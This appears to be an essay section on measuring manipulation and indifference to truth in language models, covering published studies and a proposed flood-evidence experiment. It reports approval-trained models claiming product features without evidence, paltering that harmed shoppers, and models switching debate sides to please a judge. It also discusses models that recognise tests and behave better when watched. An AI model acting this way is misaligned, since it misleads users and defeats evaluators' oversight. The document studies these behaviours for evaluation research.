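A manipulation score is more useful if it carries over from one task to another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in six settings, from negotiations to multi-step tasks that a model carries out on its own. Across 13,590 scenarios, they varied whether the instructions required honesty or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how hard the task was.

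They ranked the models by how often each manipulated in each setting, then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.055, so knowing which models manipulated most in one setting barely helped predict which would in another.

The causes differed too. The instructions and binding incentives mattered most when models could gain by misrepresenting their future actions, while task difficulty mattered most when they could gain by misrepresenting a fact. Zaman and colleagues found this division in five settings and confirmed it in a sixth they had held back.

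Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, report that Zaman and colleagues concluded from this that models have no stable propensity to manipulate. That conclusion is a little too strong. Six models are not many to rank, and a model could behave consistently within each kind of task even if its behavior differs between them. But the result does count against giving a model a single manipulation score and expecting it to apply everywhere.

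Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model rewrites a text to make it more persuasive. In others, it tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, plays a con artist asking for money, or tries to get its partner to say a secret codeword. GPT-4.1-mini played the person being persuaded in every test that needed one.

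One of the nine tests gave unreliable results. The average rank correlation among the other eight was 0.25, and correcting for random error raised it only to 0.29. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation between the eight reliable tests was zero.

Results on the five reliable tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another (0.56). Results on the three reliable tests of manipulation agreed neither with those (0.06) nor with one another (0.03). Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number tried, so this division is only suggestive. It does fit individual cases, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest argument but among the bottom two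 on all three tests of manipulation, and which refused every time to play the codeword game.

Refusals like this make a persuasion score hard to read. In one test the model has to write a paragraph supporting a false claim, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs that did support the claim, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, while the median model managed 63 per cent. Roughly speaking,

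score = share of paragraphs that support the claim × success rate of those paragraphs.

For GPT-5.6 Sol this comes to 0.36 × 0.91, or about 0.33. A model that always did as it was told and succeeded at the median rate would score 0.63, almost twice as much, despite being worse at the task whenever both models tried. (The 91 per cent may flatter GPT-5.6 Sol, since it could have chosen to support the more believable claims.)

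Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a persuasion score combines ability with willingness, and that both differ from a model's tendency to persuade people without being asked. All nine tests instructed the model to persuade, so none measured that tendency.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth by comparing what a model says with what it believes. They estimate its belief by asking it a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability, p, that it assigns to a statement being true. They then check whether it tells the user that the statement is true. The Bullshit Index is

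1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it called true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it called false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it called true. The quantity r is a correlation between belief and assertion. An index near 1 means that the model's assertions are only weakly related to its beliefs.

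Suppose customers ask a shop's chatbot whether each of four televisions has a certain kind of screen, and its degrees of belief that they do are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. An honest chatbot says yes for the first two and no for the others. Then μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and q is 0.5, so r is (0.70 / 0.354) × 0.5, or about 0.99, and the index is 0.01. The table compares this chatbot with three others that have the same beliefs.

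| Invented chatbot | Its four answers | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what it believes | yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Always says the opposite | no, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Answers without regard to its beliefs | yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| Says yes whenever it might get away with it | yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The consistent liar gets the same Bullshit Index as the honest chatbot. Liang and colleagues intend this, because Frankfurt's liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. They use the sign of r to tell the liar from the chatbot. But the liar doesn't choose its answers to show customers their reasons, so on Klenk's definition it would be indifferent to reasons even with an index of almost zero.

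Liang and colleagues calculated the index for small Llama models from Meta before and after approval training, which had rewarded them for satisfying customers in an imaginary online shop. The index was 0.285 higher after the training, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The researchers also varied what the model knew about the cheapest product. Its information might show that the product had the feature the customer wanted, show that it didn't, or not mention the feature. This is how often one of the models, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had it:

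| What the model's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80 per cent of the trained model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues argue that the training mostly left the models' beliefs unchanged and weakened the connection between those beliefs and what the models told customers. This is good evidence that training a model to please people can make it less concerned with truth, at least when the customer can't check the answer.

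The index has limits that matter for persuaders. Suppose a debater defends whichever side a coin toss assigns her. Her assertions will be unrelated to her beliefs, so her index will be close to 1 however carefully she argues. The same would be true of a model that follows instructions in any experiment that assigns sides at random. The index is undefined for a salesman who says yes to every question, because he has called nothing false and μ₀ does not exist.

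The model's beliefs also have to vary. In a second test, Liang and colleagues used only scenarios where the model had bad news to disclose, such as a fund with high risks. They reported indexes of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. If a model was nearly certain of the bad news every time, its beliefs would hardly vary and r could be small for that reason alone. (The published correlations for this test don't match the indexes either. GPT-4o-mini's is −0.48, which should give an index of 0.52. All the figures would fit if the correlations were a tenth as large, so somebody may have misplaced a decimal point.)

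Finally, the index covers only what a model asserts, and a model can palter, or mislead without asserting anything it disbelieves. Liang and colleagues measured paltering separately. It became more common after the approval training, and the associated harm to customers, measured by how well their purchases suited them, nearly doubled. Paltering was then associated with more harm than claims made without any evidence.

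### Letting the model choose its side

Letting a model choose its side gives more direct evidence of its priorities. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, models were given a description of a judge and often abandoned their earlier view for the side the judge seemed likely to favour. For example, one model had put a person's duty above revenge, so the researchers told it that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they expected no opponent, and the two OpenAI models when they expected one.

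Carro and colleagues told the judge to be objective, so it did not have the personality described to the models. Switching sides therefore gained the models nothing, and it may have lost them some debates, because they were more persuasive when defending their earlier view, whether they had chosen that side or the researchers had assigned it.

GPT-5, by contrast, gave higher quality ratings to arguments that went against the arguing model's own view. It also rated them as containing more evidence and doing more to attack the other side. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this applies to machines. A simpler possible explanation is that the models mostly held conventional views, and unconventional views take more explaining.

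The judge's bias towards one side of a question may explain the mismatch between quality and success. The judge chose the same side in about 78 to 86 per cent of repeated trials, whoever was arguing. A good argument could therefore lose to a worse one for the side the judge favoured.

None of this establishes indifference to reasons, since the models were told to win and not to concede once a debate had begun, and the questions were matters of opinion. A better experiment would use questions that the evidence settles, without telling the model to win.

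### Crossing the evidence with the user's belief

Suppose researchers invent a village that flooded on the day a new sluice gate opened. They write two evidence files that differ only in the river gauge readings. In one file the water starts to rise an hour after the gate opened, and in the other it had been rising since the night before. The model gets one file at random. A user who cannot see the file mentions that she does or doesn't blame the gate, then asks what caused the flood. The instructions don't mention winning, persuading or pleasing anybody.

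The researchers then record how often the model argues that the gate was to blame. The percentages in this table are invented to show what an indifferent model that seeks approval and a model guided by reasons might do.

| | User blames the gate | User does not blame the gate |
|---|---|---|
| **File points to the gate** | Indifferent 92%, guided 94% | Indifferent 12%, guided 88% |
| **File clears the gate** | Indifferent 88%, guided 14% | Indifferent 8%, guided 6% |

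The two models behave almost identically when the file agrees with the user, and differently when it doesn't. Most ordinary conversations with a chatbot don't reveal whether the file and the user disagree.

Two numbers summarize the table for each model. The effect of the evidence is the average change when the researchers swap the files and keep the user the same. It is ((92 − 88) + (12 − 8)) / 2, or 4 percentage points, for the indifferent model and ((94 − 14) + (88 − 6)) / 2, or 81 points, for the guided model. The effect of the user's belief is the average change when the researchers swap the user and keep the files the same. It is 80 points for the indifferent model and 7 for the guided one.

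The effect of the evidence matters more than the effect of the user's opinion, because a model can be indifferent to reasons without flattering the user. A model that a company had trained to sell flood insurance might blame the weather in every cell of the table, whatever the evidence or the user's opinion, so both effects would be zero.

It is important that the user can't see the file or find out the answer later, because concern for reasons is easiest to detect when it brings the persuader no advantage. If she could check, a model that cared only about her approval would have a motive to follow the evidence, just as Gorin's politician had a motive to use good arguments.

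Even a large effect of the evidence would show only how the model chooses a side. The health official who checked every fact and then advertised with a catchy tune also chose the right side, but Klenk's definition concerns how someone chooses the means of persuasion. The researchers therefore need a second stage. Once the model has reached a conclusion, they could let it choose between two messages to send to the user, one explaining the gauge readings and the other telling a touching story about a villager who lost her piano. They would tell the model how many earlier readers each message convinced, and vary those numbers.

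If the model always picks whichever message convinced more people, it is choosing by effect alone. If it keeps explaining the readings when the story has convinced 60 people in 100 and the explanation only 55, it seems to give weight to revealing reasons for its own sake. The researchers could widen the gap to find out how much persuasive effect the model will give up. This test lets an experimenter control Klenk's comparison between the method an influencer used and the one it would have used to reveal reasons. It also distinguishes the politician from a sincere environmentalist, since the two look the same until a slogan works better than an argument.

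### Three further checks

The first check is to repeat the conversations with an instruction to use only accurate claims and see how much persuasion the model loses. The loss can be written as

1 − (change in belief with the instruction / change in belief without it).

Suppose that, without the instruction, each model moves users by 12 points when it argues for the side the file supports. If the guided model still moves them by 11.5 points with the instruction, it has lost 4 per cent of its effect. If the indifferent model drops to 7 points, it has lost 42 per cent, which suggests that much of its persuasion came from claims it was not entitled to make.

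The comparison has to use the side that the evidence supports, because a weak case loses more persuasiveness under a truth constraint, whoever is arguing it. GPT-4o's case did so when it promoted conspiracy theories. A small loss is also less informative than a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive, so a model might fabricate freely and be just as persuasive when it stopped. Evaluators therefore also need to count the fabricated claims.

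Another test is whether the model concedes to sound objections more often than to unsound ones. Halfway through the conversation, the user raises either a sound objection, based on something in the file that the model left out, or an unsound one of the same length and tone. To use invented figures again, a flatterer might concede to 80 per cent of the sound objections and 75 per cent of the unsound ones, a stubborn advocate to 5 per cent of each, and a model guided by reasons to 80 per cent and 10 per cent. Either rate alone is weak evidence of whether the model responds to reasons, so the test compares the two.

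Conceding can be a tactic, since admitting a small point makes a speaker seem fair. Researchers should therefore also check whether the model's conclusion, or at least its stated confidence, changes. A model that says "that's a fair point" but changes neither has not responded to the reason.

The last check is to look inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers, and researchers can train a small program called a probe to predict from those numbers whether a statement is true. If the probe also works on new statements, the numbers contain information about whether statements are true. But that information may have no influence on what the model says. Similarly, a museum guide can know that a story about a painting is false and still tell it on every tour because visitors like it.

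To find out whether the information has any influence, the researchers would have to change it. They could alter the numbers the probe reads so that it classes "the river was already rising" as false, leave the file alone, and see whether the model stops using that claim. If the model used the claim just as often, its representation of truth was probably not affecting its choice of arguments. The researchers would also need to try random changes of the same size, in case any disturbance made the model drop the claim.

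This check can go wrong in several ways. The probe may have picked up something that usually goes along with truth, such as how often people repeat a statement. A liar's statements also depend on what the liar believes, so the direction of the change matters, as it does with the Bullshit Index. Finally, a statement can be true without being a reason for anything, so even if the sluice gate is green, that has no bearing on who flooded the village.

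### Refusals, ignorance and models that recognise a test

A model can seem to respond to reasons because it has learned not to discuss certain subjects. Someone who tested it only on chemtrails would see it reject the badly supported side every time, and might not realise that it would reject that side even if the evidence for chemtrails were excellent.

Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) show in *Capability Is Not Propensity* how refusals can hide a tendency. They asked seven models to help one side in ten invented local disputes, such as where to put bike lanes or a homeless shelter. In one version, they asked for honest advocacy. In another, they asked for the sharpest framing, with brief caveats and less space for the other side's concerns. In a third, they asked the model to make it sound as if reasonable people already agreed.

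Claude Haiku refused or redirected every request of the third kind, so a test with only those requests would have given it a perfect record. But when the researchers asked for a sharper framing, its average score for helping to manipulate rose from 1.0 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, and its score for preserving opposing concerns fell from 5.0 to 2.8. The second score clearly fell for six of the seven models, and the seventh had started low. The study was a small pilot, and a Claude model did most of the scoring. Whatever the exact numbers, a test that treats every refusal as good behaviour will give the same result to two models that both refuse, even if they would respond very differently to a subtler request.

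The invented flood avoids most of this problem. Developers are unlikely to have trained a model to refuse questions about sluice gates, and a model following a fixed rule would give the same answer after the researchers swapped the files. But a model following a rule such as "agree with the official report" could still appear concerned with reasons if the official report was always right. The researchers should sometimes put the decisive readings in the official report and sometimes in a farmer's diary that contradicts it. They should also report refusals separately instead of scoring them as zero persuasion.

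A model that doesn't understand the evidence will look indifferent to it. Given a file about a flood, for example, a weak model might not see why it matters when the river began to rise. Researchers can check for this by giving the same file to a fresh copy of the model, with no user to please, and asking what the file shows. If the copy can't explain the evidence, they should exclude the model's results.

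A model that passes that quiz may still understand the file less well while arguing. The Old Bailey prosecutor was worse at recognising its own inventions during a trial than when the researchers asked about them separately, so it would be sensible to quiz the model in both situations.

It would also help to test a third version of the file with the gauge readings missing, since a model without the answer can still respond that the answer is unknown. After approval training, Llama-3-8b usually responded that a product had the feature even when it had no information about it. The missing information alone doesn't explain this, because before the training it had usually responded that it didn't know.

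The hardest problem is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Using an invented village protects the test against refusal rules, but it also makes the test easier to recognise, because a short, tidy file in which one reading settles everything looks like something a researcher wrote. Real disputes from a local archive would look more natural, but some of them may be in the model's training data.

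A model's behaviour can depend on who it is talking to. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues when simulated users replaced people, and attributed this to differences in how the simulated users talked. The model may also have detected that the users were simulated, but the study did not test this. Researchers could make the flood conversation gradually more realistic, for example by burying the gauge readings in forty pages of council minutes and having the user ask about her insurance first. If the effect of the evidence then fell from 81 points to 30, and the model still passed the quiz on the longer file, the higher figure would probably reflect good behaviour under observation. If the effect stayed the same, that would be reassuring, but a model that was very good at detecting tests could produce the same result.

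The models that Zaman and colleagues tested behaved very differently from one setting to another, so the experiment also needs to cover more than one topic. The same design would work for a shop assistant with a file on a television, or a health adviser with a file on a supplement. A model might follow the evidence closely when discussing floods but hardly at all when selling something. It would then be guided by reasons in the first job and indifferent to them in the second, and averaging the two scores would hide that difference.
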